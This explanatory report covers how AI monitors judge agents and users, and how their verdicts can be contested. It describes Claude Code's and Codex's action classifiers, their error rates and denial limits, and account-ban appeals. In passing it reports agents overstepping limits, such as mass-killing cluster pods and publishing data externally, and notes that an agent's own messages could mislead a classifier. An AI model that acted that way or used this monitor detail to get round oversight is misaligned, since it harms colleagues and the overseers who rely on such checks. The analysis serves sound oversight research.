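# Appeals against AI monitors: how to structure them and who should pay

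## What does it mean to contest an AI monitor's verdict?

An AI monitor is an automated system that judges whether a user or an AI agent is breaking a rule. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks on its own by running commands, editing files or sending messages. The operator is the company or public body that runs the monitor and sets its rules. When the monitor finds a violation, a consequence usually follows at once. The verdict, or flag, is the finding and its consequence.

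AI monitors make mistakes, and someone harmed by one may want the case reviewed. Whoever contests a verdict is the appellant. An AI agent can also be an appellant, but only through the person or firm it works for. The reviewer decides the appeal and may be an employee of the operator, another model, or an outside body such as an ombudsman. Preparing and deciding an appeal both take time and money, which someone has to provide.

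### From a blocked command to a closed account

The mildest verdict stops one action by an agent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) checks commands and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that this check would become the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Similarly, OpenAI's developer documentation says that when its agent Codex needs to reach beyond the sandbox, the walled-off area in which it normally works, a separate reviewer agent can rule on the request and give a reason. A wrongful block usually does little harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that the agent has to retry once and then tends to find another way.

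Restricted access lasts longer and affects the user more. Anthropic's model Fable 5 has classifiers that screen for biology requests that could help someone build a weapon. When one flags a request, a less capable model answers instead. OpenAI restricts accounts by age, using a model that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the hours when they are active. Adults whom the model wrongly classifies as minors can restore full access by sending a selfie to an identity-verification firm, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*.

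In the most severe cases, the operator closes the account. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated breaches of the usage policy and sign-ups from unsupported countries among the grounds for a ban. OpenAI also deactivates accounts whose holders ignore warnings or fail to complete an identity check. A wrongful closure differs in kind from a wrongful block, even if the same kind of software produced both, because a user who relies on the service for work loses all of it at once.

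These verdicts also affect people who have no part in them. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of processors. The classifier stopped it. If it hadn't, much of the loss could have fallen on colleagues who never saw the session. In another case, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to somebody else. When a missed violation involves biology, the person harmed could be anyone. Such people rarely learn that a monitor let something through, and they have no verdict to appeal. Appeals therefore correct only false alarms, unless the operator has some other way to hear from people hurt by missed violations.

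### Contesting a verdict and working around it

A user whose request Fable 5 blocks can edit the message and try again, or can report that the block was a mistake. Only reporting the mistake contests the verdict. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking "recourse". A person who seeks recourse accepts the decision as valid and asks what to change to get a different one, while a person who contests it presumes from the start that it may be wrong. The difference also matters to the operator, because a user who rewords a harmless question without reporting the block gives no sign that the monitor erred.

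Scholars disagree about how much the term "contestability" should cover. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines it narrowly as providing information on which a person can base a demand that a past decision be revoked. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) includes the procedure for challenging a decision, which it pieces together from 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The person has to know that a decision was made and that there is a way to challenge it. They need some explanation, to judge whether a challenge is worth the trouble, and then a clear route to a reviewer, who issues a new decision. The broader definition is more useful for discussing costs because each of these steps costs money.

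The first step, being notified of the verdict, fails more often than one might expect. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had decided to make visible a set of Fable 5 safeguards against work on frontier language models, and had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Until then, a researcher who got a worse answer had no visible verdict to contest. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which concerns automated decisions by American government agencies, calls notice a prerequisite of contestability, and the same applies to a private service. Later steps fail too. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Many of them had found no instructions for appealing, or had filed an appeal and received no reply.

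### How a monitor goes wrong

A monitor makes a false positive error when it flags permitted conduct and a false negative error when it misses a violation. The false positive rate is the share of permitted cases that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of violations that it misses.

Most monitors can be set to make fewer errors of one kind by making more of the other. A monitor in effect estimates the probability that a case is a violation and flags the case if that probability exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent people. Claude Code's classifier, for example, has a fast first stage, tuned to err towards blocking, and a slower second stage that re-examines whatever the first one flags. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and both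 stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 dangerous actions collected from real sessions. The 17% is rough because the sample is small, but one would expect the miss rate to rise.

Where a miss could be catastrophic, an operator may choose to err heavily on the side of blocking. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would hurt many legitimate users. It describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely benign. An update in August 2026 cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests.

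A threshold works as intended only if the monitor is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often violations occur. For example, about 80% of the sessions it scores at 80% should be violations. If an operator has chosen to act only above 90%, but the monitor gives a score of 95% to a type of session that is a violation only 40% of the time, the operator will flag people it should leave alone by its own standard.

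Freiesleben and colleagues build their account of contestability on this gap. The user in that example can contest the verdict on what they call epistemic grounds, by arguing that, given the evidence, the probability never reached the threshold. Two kinds of evidence would support this claim: an error in the data the monitor used, or "predictive multiplicity", meaning that other models with equally good credentials disagree about the case. Now take a user who broke no rule, but whose session looked exactly like sessions that are violations 95% of the time. The verdict is false even though the monitor made no mistake with the evidence it had. Freiesleben and colleagues call this user's grounds normative. The user needs a further fact that overrules the prediction, as a selfie or an identity document overrules a guess about age. Appellants often already have such a fact, but only the operator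 is likely to have the data and the rival models, and Freiesleben and colleagues observe that decision makers often have little incentive to share such evidence. They leave aside the complaint that the rule is bad or the threshold too low, which evidence about one session can't settle because it concerns the operator's policy.

### Why rare violations produce many wrongful flags

How often a monitor's flags are right depends on how common violations are, even if its false positive rate is only 0.4%. Suppose 0.1% of one million sessions are violations, and the monitor catches 90% of them and flags 0.4% of innocent sessions. It would flag 900 violations and 3,996 innocent sessions, so about 82% of its flags would be wrong.

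| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Innocent sessions | 3,996 | 995,004 | 999,000 |
| Total | 4,896 | 995,104 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 4,896 flags, 3,996 (about 82%) are wrong. The monitor wrongly flags a tiny fraction of innocent sessions, but there are 999 innocent sessions for every violation. If violations made up 1% of sessions instead, about 31% of the same monitor's flags would be wrong. With violations at the original 0.1% of sessions, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.09% for most flags to be right.

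Statisticians call neglecting this effect the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson applied it to software that looks for break-ins on computer systems, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a detector. In an earlier version, Axelsson (1999) put the required rate at around 1 in 100,000 and wondered whether any system could reach it. In the table above, that rate would leave about ten wrongful flags.

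If the monitor in the table were well calibrated, it would give the sessions it flags an average probability of about 18%. Either the operator has set a low threshold, perhaps for good reason, or the monitor's probabilities are too high, and an outsider who sees only the verdicts can't tell which.

An outsider also can't infer the error rate from the appeals. Suppose that 245 of the 4,896 flags are appealed and reviewers reverse 147 of those 245. The appeal rate (appeals filed as a share of verdicts) is 5%, and the overturn rate (verdicts reversed as a share of appeals decided) is 60%. Neither is close to the 82% of flags that were wrong, and even if every reversal was deserved, appeals corrected fewer than 4% of the wrongful flags.

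### Four costs

The standard economic treatment of such problems is Richard Posner's *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration* (1973). It divides the costs of a legal system into "error costs", the social losses when the system reaches the wrong result, and "direct costs", such as the time of lawyers, judges and litigants. On this view, a good procedure minimises the sum of the two, so it makes no sense to spend another dollar on procedure to save 50 cents' worth of error.

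For an AI monitor, error costs and direct costs each have two parts. Error costs include the harm from a wrongful flag, which falls first on the user, and the harm from a missed violation, which often falls on third parties. The direct costs of an appeal are the appellant's cost of preparing it and the review cost of deciding it. The appellant's cost need not be money. For example, OpenAI asks users for a photograph of their face in its age check. *AppealMod* (2023) presents a system that deliberately makes content moderation appeals more work for appellants in order to reduce the work for moderators.

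To illustrate Posner's test with invented prices, suppose a review costs $20 and the reviewer is always right. In the example above, reviewing a flag picked at random removes about $4 of expected harm if a wrongful flag costs the user $5, as with the blocked command, and about $408 if it costs the user $500, as with the closed account. Only the review of the closed account is worth its price. Real reviewers make mistakes, and one who reverses a correct flag adds to the harm from missed violations. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person to an automated process does not guarantee better outcomes.

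A cost rule, which says who pays for an appeal, directly allocates only the two direct costs, but it also changes the error costs through incentives. In Posner's example, a company whose activities sometimes injure strangers must pay for every injury it causes, so it buys safety equipment up to the point where more would cost more than it saves. If legal errors let it escape some of the bill, it buys less. An operator that bears none of the harm from wrongful flags similarly has less reason to prevent them. Making it pay for the appeals it loses gives it a reason to flag fewer innocent people, though perhaps also to let more violations pass. A high fee deters some wrongly flagged people from appealing, so the errors stand, while a free appeal attracts some people who did break the rule. Lawfare points out that one challenge can uncover a systemic error, in which case the appellant bears the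 expense but everyone else affected by the same fault also benefits.

### The cost rules

Under the own-costs rule, which lawyers call the American rule, each side pays its own costs, whoever wins. Under the loser-pays rule, or English rule, the loser pays both sides' costs. One-way cost shifting reimburses one side if it wins but does not make it pay the other's costs if it loses. Molot (2013) gives the example of American civil rights and antitrust cases, where the rule favours winning plaintiffs. A refundable deposit is a sum that the appellant pays on filing and gets back if the appeal succeeds. A challenge allowance grants a fixed number of challenges and deducts only those that fail, as in tennis. A default decision, which isn't strictly a cost rule, is a ruling against one side because it did not supply the evidence. It still affects how much a party will spend, since one that saves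 money by staying silent loses the case.

In court, the public pays for much of the judge's time, and the rules above mostly cover the cost of the parties' own lawyers. An appeal to an AI company has no publicly funded judge, so its cost rule must also specify who pays the reviewer.

Operators already make decisions of this sort in their billing. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* states that when a classifier blocks a request before the model has produced any output, the user still pays if the classifier concerns biology, frontier model development or distillation (attempts to copy a model by training another on its output). In other categories the request is free. Anthropic says it charges for these blocks to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that its false positive rates are lowest in these categories. The rule charges users where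 the verdict is most likely to be right, but a user whose harmless question is blocked in one of these categories still pays.

Hardly anyone has studied cost rules for AI monitors specifically. Freiesleben and colleagues describe even the wider subject, the contesting of algorithmic decisions, as under-researched, particularly on the technical side. Lyons and colleagues drew four policy questions from the Australian submissions: what people can contest, who may do so, who is accountable and what type of review they get. None of the four covers who pays, though some respondents wanted the process to be affordable, and the software company Adobe thought that mandatory internal review could be a heavy burden on small businesses.

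Most of the evidence therefore has to come from other fields. Economists have studied legal fees for decades, and the survey *Fee Shifting in Litigation* covers how fees affect whether people sue, whether the other side defends, how much both spend and whether they settle. Courts are also an established model for algorithmic appeals. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a workshop paper in which Vaccaro and Karahalios looked for lessons in the court system, credit scoring and insurance claims. Social media platforms and public agencies handle large numbers of appeals, so they are closer to an AI company in scale. None of these matches AI monitoring exactly. A lawsuit is usually worth enough to justify some expense, while a blocked command may delay its user by a few seconds. Neither party to a lawsuit employs the judge, but the reviewer of a monitor's verdict may be a second model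 belonging to the company that ran the first.

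## What can users do today when an AI company restricts or bans them?

A user who loses a Claude or ChatGPT account can appeal for free to the company that closed it. Both companies describe the process on their help pages. The user receives an email, fills in a form and waits for an answer. While waiting, they can't use the service, and they may not know what the company thinks they did.

### From the ban to the answer

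Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI commits to giving users much notice. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) let the company cut off access "at any time without notice" if it believes that the user broke the terms. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) let the company close an account whose use could cause "risk or harm" to anyone, even if the user broke no specific rule.

Some users get a warning before they get a ban. Anthropic lets people contest a warning by email, and appealing at this stage is least disruptive because they still have the account. Others learn of the problem only when they lose the account. Amir6, in *None-US Claude users*, described waking up in June 2026 to an email about "suspicious signals" that pointed to a breach of Anthropic's rules on supported countries. Anthropic at least named a rule. A developer in Kazakhstan, who posted *API Organization Deactivated Without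 Prior Warning* (2026) on OpenAI's forum, said that OpenAI never did, either in the notice or when it rejected the appeal. These are the users' own accounts, and an outsider can't check whether they had broken a rule. But innocent users who aren't told which rule they supposedly broke have to guess what evidence would help their appeal.

To appeal to Anthropic, the user logs in with the banned account and fills in a form. OpenAI includes an appeal link in its email notice and has a separate web form for people who can't open that email. It asks for the account's identifiers, some context about how the user used the service, and details of any unauthorised card charges. It asks about charges because it suspends accounts that it thinks someone has taken over, so some people who appeal are victims of hacking.

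Anthropic's Safeguards team, which enforces the company's rules, handles its appeals. Neither company sets a deadline or commits to having a person read every appeal. Anthropic currently warns that a recent launch is slowing its replies, and an older version of its form, *Account Ban Appeal*, had nearly the same warning. A fast answer isn't necessarily better. The developer in Kazakhstan dealt with an AI support agent, got a generic refusal in under 24 hours, and was told that OpenAI would consider no further appeals. In another thread, *Account Deactivated*, a user reported an automated rejection. A support representative then recommended a second appeal, but the user said the system would not accept it.

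Outside bodies hear some appeals in Europe under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. But only some features of Claude.ai fall under that law, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

The more of their work users keep in an account, the more they lose while they wait. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, though it may restrict the export for certain violations. The user in *Account Deactivated* was desperate to recover years of work. In a business, the loss can spread quickly. The blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* cites a Tom's Hardware report that Belo, an Argentine startup, lost more than 60 Claude accounts for about 15 hours and could appeal only through a Google Form. Anthropic now gives members of a paused organisation a button to request a review.

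The same post mentions Peter Steinberger, the creator of the agent software OpenClaw. Anthropic suspended him, then reinstated him within hours after the case drew public attention. Publicity may work as an informal appeal, but few users can count on it. The user in *Account Deactivated* pointed out that they did not have "thousands of followers".

### What other companies publish

Google users describe a similar process, but with delays and incomplete instructions. In *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026), a user who had lost access to Google's programming tool Antigravity appealed through a Google Form. Google had indicated that the account would be back within 24 to 72 hours, but the user was still waiting after more than 90 hours. In *Terms of Service Violation Appeal*, another user received an error message from Google's Gemini CLI with instructions to appeal, but had to ask on the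 forum where to do so.

ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reproduces a clause in which the French company Mistral AI reserves the right to suspend or permanently close accounts. The clause does not mention appeals, although Mistral may allow them elsewhere. ConductAtlas also quotes OpenAI's usage policies, under which a user "may have the ability to appeal". This is weaker than OpenAI's terms of use, under which a user who suspects an error can file an appeal.

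OpenAI's help pages on deactivated accounts contain no figures on how many people appeal or how many succeed. Anthropic does publish such figures.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic counts bans, appeals and reversals for each half-year. It reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The two rates below are calculated from its rounded counts.

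| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeal rate | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The overturn rate here is approximate. It is reversals divided by appeals filed, because Anthropic does not publish how many appeals it has decided. If many appeals were still undecided in June 2026, the rate among decided appeals was higher. Some reversals may also be of appeals filed in the previous half-year.

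Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and appeals rose about as much, while reversals rose about 25-fold. At the old overturn rate, Anthropic would have reversed about 13,000 bans in early 2026 instead of 42,000. Its monitors may have begun to catch more innocent people, or its reviewers may have become more generous or had better evidence. The mix of bans may also have changed. If more of them concerned location, more appeals might succeed, because a user can more easily prove where they live than what they meant by a question about malware. In August 2025 Anthropic described its bans as a response to breaches of its usage policy, and in January 2026 it added breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. That wider description already covered the second half of 2025, so it can't by itself explain the jump in early 2026, and Anthropic does not break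 the totals down by the reason for the ban.

The figures also don't show how many bans were wrong. If reviewers decided every appeal correctly and every user who didn't appeal deserved the ban, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts in early 2026, or 0.4% of the total. If users who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the number was about 1.2 million. The true number could also be lower than 42,000, because reviewers can reinstate users who did break the rules.

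About 96% of the banned accounts produced no appeal, and Anthropic does not report why. A spammer with a hundred accounts has little reason to contest the loss of one. A wrongly banned user might simply open an account elsewhere, or might never find the form. It would help to know how many of the banned accounts were fraudulent or duplicates. If 10 million of the 11.4 million belonged to fraudsters who never appeal, the appeal rate among everyone else would be about 28% instead of 3.5%, and the system would look far more accessible.

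### Paying with a passport

In some cases, users can contest a flag on their account by proving who they are. *Anthropic says Claude may want to see your ID* (2026) describes a privacy policy, in effect from July 2026, that lets Anthropic ask for identity documents. Anthropic said the change gives people a way to appeal when it flags their account for possible fraud, where it might otherwise have banned them outright. According to The State of AI, the policy applies to consumer accounts but not business customers.

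The appellant pays no fee for an identity check, but has to provide documents and give up time and some privacy. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical identity document, such as a passport or driver's licence, and may also require a live selfie. Persona, an outside verification firm, holds the images. Anthropic decides how long they are kept and can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Someone whose check fails gets several attempts and can then contact Anthropic.

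A passport check can show that an account belongs to a real adult and make it harder for a fraudster to run many accounts with one face, but it can't show that a question about toxins was innocent. A user who passes the check may still lose the account for breaking the usage policy, and must then file an ordinary appeal.

Identity documents help most when a company has wrongly guessed a user's age. If OpenAI's model mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult keeps the account but gets a version for teenagers, which limits content such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay. Persona, which checks ages for OpenAI, may in some countries ask for an identity document instead of a selfie, or for both, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Persona deletes selfies and documents within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once the user has verified their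 age, OpenAI stops running the prediction on that account. However, OpenAI does not offer verification to every account, and a fault in its mobile apps currently shows the option to some people who can't use it.

Some adults object to the remedy itself. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* (2026) reports that they mind the extra click less than having to hand over more personal details because a chatbot misread them. An adult who refuses can keep using the teenage version, which is more limited. Anthropic, by contrast, only accepts adults. It offers age checks through another firm, Yoti, whose methods include estimating age from a selfie (SQ Magazine, 2026). Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) lists use by under-18s among the grounds for a ban, so an adult who is mistaken for a minor and can't correct the error may lose the whole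 account.

### Verification for security professionals

Professional security testers write the same kinds of requests as attackers, so they often trigger the classifiers that screen for cyberattacks. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer to relax these safeguards for users who prove they are legitimate professionals.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme is now called Daybreak Access. Individual applicants need a paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key, and they must pass an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that OpenAI looks at signals such as the health of the applicant's device. If OpenAI turns an applicant down, its support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. Approved users get fewer refusals, but only on some models. On GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI keeps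 its standard safeguards unless the user has the higher tier, Daybreak Red, which individuals can't apply for.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, and individuals can apply for the lowest, Defense Access. They need a paid plan and a photo ID, and must normally let Anthropic retain their data. The company aims to answer these applications within two days and lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. Companies that do offensive testing wait longer and must provide more evidence, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. Applicants can also fail for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Anthropic said in an October 2026 version of the programme's page that it takes a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

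These schemes grant permission for future work but do not review the block that drove the user to apply, so they are closer to recourse, in Freiesleben and colleagues' sense, than to an appeal. They also don't end false positives, and Anthropic tells approved users to expect some blocks on permitted work. OpenAI invites approved users to contest a single verdict by contacting support when a clearly defensive request fails, but they must provide the request's identifier, the exact error message and a redacted description of the task.

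In one case, OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its verification process and then removed access from the affected individual accounts. It apologised and said the error was its own, but the users had to verify again and reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access.

### Who bears the costs

Filing an ordinary appeal is free but takes the user some time. The operator pays for the review. Anthropic does not publish what a review costs, but at an assumed $20 each, the 398,000 appeals of early 2026 would have cost about $8 million, or about $190 for every ban reversed. In the previous half-year, when fewer appeals succeeded, each reversal would have cost about $610 at the same assumed price.

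Users bear most of the loss from a wrongful ban. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, a subscriber removed for a violation gets no refund. If Anthropic ends a subscription for any other reason, it refunds the unused part, provided the subscription was bought through its website. A wrongly banned user therefore gets no refund under these terms as long as Anthropic believes there was a violation. Even so, one suspended user, Amir6, received refunds for both the monthly membership and unused credits at the time of the suspension. Payments to OpenAI are non-refundable unless the law requires otherwise. OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* also let the company suspend or terminate a prepaid balance. In *My account has been deactivated*, one forum user reported losing access to about $400.

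Neither company's consumer terms provide for compensation when an appeal succeeds. Anthropic excludes liability for suspending a service and, as far as the law allows, for damages of every kind. It also caps its total liability at the greater of $100 or the last six months' fees, while OpenAI's cap is the greater of $100 or twelve months' fees for the service in question. For someone who pays $20 a month, the caps are $120 at Anthropic and $240 at OpenAI. A freelancer who misses a deadline because of a wrongful ban could easily lose more than that. ConductAtlas reads Anthropic's commercial terms as excluding liability to businesses for profits or data lost through a suspension.

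European consumers have somewhat more protection. Anthropic's terms for them apply the no-refund rule only to "material" breaches and require 30 days' notice if the company ends a subscription when there has been no such breach. These consumers keep their statutory rights and can sue in their local courts. The liability cap is similar, at €100 or six months' fees, and Anthropic excludes lost profits on the ground that the contract forbids business use.

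A user who still wants compensation has to start a legal dispute. Anthropic's American terms send such disputes to the courts in San Francisco. OpenAI's send most of them to a private arbitrator, after up to 60 days of informal negotiation, unless the user opted out in time or goes to a small claims court. OpenAI's users can't bring a class action, but the arbitration service groups similar claims into batches of up to 50 when the same lawyers file at least 25 of them, and charges one set of fees per batch. OpenAI promises not to seek its legal costs from the user unless the arbitrator finds the claim frivolous. Even so, the user would have to spend time, and perhaps pay a lawyer, on a claim that the cap may limit to $240.

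## How does an AI agent contest a blocked action, and who pays for it?

An AI agent has no money, so it can't pay a fee or risk a deposit. Contesting a blocked action still uses computing power and time, and often the attention of the person the agent works for. That person or their employer pays for the computing and loses the time and attention.

Computing is usually the cheapest part of contesting a block. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text a few characters long. OpenAI's *Codex rate card* lists prices for the model GPT-6.1 Sol of 250 credits per million tokens it writes and 2.5 credits per million tokens it rereads from text it has recently processed. If a blocked agent rereads 100,000 tokens of earlier work and writes 1,000 new ones to try again, the retry costs half a credit, compared with 2 to 15 credits for a typical task on the same model.

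The user's attention costs far more. OpenAI estimates that Codex costs about $100 to $200 per developer per month, or $5 to $10 per working day. A developer on $60 an hour earns that in five to ten minutes. A ten-minute interruption can cost as much as a day of Codex use, which helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic have both built systems that resolve most blocks without involving the user.

### Codex: a second agent at the edge of the sandbox

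By default, Codex can read files, edit the ones in a chosen folder and run local commands. It needs permission for anything beyond this sandbox, such as most network connections. Until April 2026, users either answered each request themselves or gave the agent full access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that answering each request worked badly at OpenAI. Some users got tired of the prompts and switched to full access, some wrote permissions so broad that they covered almost anything, and others approved commands they didn't understand.

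Auto-review sends these requests to a second agent instead. OpenAI calls this agent a reviewer, but it acts as a monitor because it issues the first verdict. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent receives a condensed record of the session and the exact action that Codex wants to take, but not Codex's private reasoning. It can also look up missing context, though it rarely does.

When the monitor denies a request, Codex receives a reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. It may continue only if it has a materially safer alternative. Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. After 3 denials in a row, or 10 within the last 50 reviews, the software ends the turn, which is the work that follows a user's message. If a check times out, Codex instead receives a message that the timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe.

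Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the monitor, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent continued by a safer path, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, someone would have had to review all 720 requests, which would take two hours at ten seconds each. Answering the three remaining questions would take six minutes, even at two minutes each. The proportions depend on the work and on how the user has set up the sandbox, and the snapshot doesn't show how many of the seven denials were wrong.

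The four safer paths count as recourse in Freiesleben and colleagues' sense because the agent accepted the verdict and did something else. If the monitor was wrong in those cases, nobody contested the error. Only the three questions to the user could have led to an appeal.

To appeal, the user opens a list of up to ten recent denials and approves one of them. OpenAI limits the approval to one retry of that exact action in the same context. The monitor then reviews the retry, taking the user's approval into account, but can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

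Sending an appeal back to the monitor that issued the verdict makes more sense here than it would for a closed account, because many denials depend on what the user wanted. The monitor may correctly identify that a command deletes files and lack only evidence that the user asked for that, which the user's approval provides. If the monitor has misjudged what the command does, the approval adds little, and the monitor may repeat the mistake on the retry.

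### Claude Code: only the user's word counts

Anthropic's auto mode works in much the same way, except that the agent can't argue its own case. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes everything the agent writes about them. Otherwise an agent could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. In Anthropic's tests, including the agent's messages and the results of its commands made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions.

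After a denial, the agent gets a reason, usually just the name of the rule, such as "Production Deploy", according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The agent then looks for a safer path. A written explanation would make it easier to judge whether the denial was a mistake, although users can look up the rule's full wording. After 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Users can't change either limit. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action.

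Claude Code notifies the user of each block and lists the action, and the user can approve it there or write a message allowing it. The message has to be specific. For example, a force push overwrites the recorded history of a software project and can destroy other people's work. The message "You can force-push" doesn't clear the block because it doesn't name the branch (the line of development) that the agent may overwrite. An approval normally covers one action, so the classifier will block the next force push too.

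Some denials can't be overturned in this way. Under Anthropic's rules, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants the transfer has to leave auto mode. In one incident inside the company, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. The classifier denied this, and the user had to decide what to do next.

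Unattended runs pose a harder problem because there may be nobody to ask. Anthropic originally ended such a run when it reached the limit on denials, but now keeps the action blocked and lets the agent continue with the rest of the task. This preserves the other work, but the result may be missing a step.

### Why a wrongful block costs about one retry

Suppose an agent takes 500 harmless actions in a session, and the classifier wrongly blocks each with a probability of 0.4%, the rate in Anthropic's internal traffic. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰, or about 87%. Ending the session at the first block would therefore cut most sessions of this length short. If the agent can continue after a block, it will instead need an average of two retries per session.

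When a retry is cheap, the monitor should also block at a lower probability of a violation. Let *p* be that probability, *H* the harm if the action goes through, and *R* the cost of blocking a harmless action. Allowing the action has an expected cost of *pH*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*, so blocking is cheaper whenever *p* is above *R*/(*R* + *H*). If the harm is $500 and a wrongful block ends a session worth $50, the monitor should block only above about 9%. If a wrongful block costs a 50-cent retry instead, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Most flags at that threshold would be wrong, which would be intolerable for account bans but may be reasonable for commands.

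This argument depends on the agent finding another way to do the job, which it often does. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials. When there is no safer route to the same result, a wrongful block takes some of the user's attention and may cause a long delay. For example, an agent that stops to ask a question at one in the morning may have to wait until its user wakes up.

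The argument also assumes that errors are independent, and they often aren't. If the classifier blocked harmless actions at random, it would block three given actions in a row about once in 16 million times. A run of three denials therefore suggests either that the agent is persisting with something it shouldn't do or that the classifier is wrong about a whole type of action. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure. A person needs to look in either case, so a short streak is a good trigger for escalation even though a single denial isn't.

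If the monitor is wrong about a whole type of action, approving each instance wastes the user's time. Claude Code users can instead describe the servers, code repositories and storage that their organisation trusts. Claude Code can draft this list from the user's project and recent sessions. Anthropic recommends starting with the company's own code repositories and main internal services, which removes the most common false positives. OpenAI similarly advises users to adjust the sandbox if too many mundane actions need review, rather than teach the monitor to approve them forever.

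Writing such a list takes the user some effort once and prevents many later appeals, but it fixes the problem only for that user or organisation. Claude Code also has a command for reporting false positives to Anthropic, which could correct the classifier for everyone, though the user who sends the report gets little in return.

### Who pays for the monitor

Monitoring also uses tokens, even when the monitor blocks nothing. In Claude Code, a separate check sends part of the session's record and the proposed action to the classifier, and the action waits for the result. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* of a small effect on token use, cost and delay.

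On 7 August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the classifier's tokens. It planned to do the same for Enterprise and pay-by-use customers within about a month. According to dsebastien's user notes, *Claude Code Auto Mode*, the change reached these customers on 19 September, when the check moved to the server by default. Where the server can't do the check, Claude Code still sends separate classifier requests, which Anthropic counts towards these customers' token usage.

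Similarly, OpenAI's Auto-review checks are free and don't count towards plan limits if the user signs in with a ChatGPT account, according to *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*.

Users who pay for each check have a reason to turn checks off. In the OpenAI forum thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer noticed that Auto-review accounted for far more turns than the models they had chosen, on a dashboard showing 12,092 turns in a month. The customer asked whether these turns counted against paid usage and how to disable them. Someone replied that if the checks used too many tokens, the customer could turn them off or loosen the policy. This is one anecdote, and the checks may well have been free, but it shows how worry about a bill can lead a customer to question the monitor. If a customer turns it off, colleagues and outsiders who had no say in the decision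 may also lose some protection.

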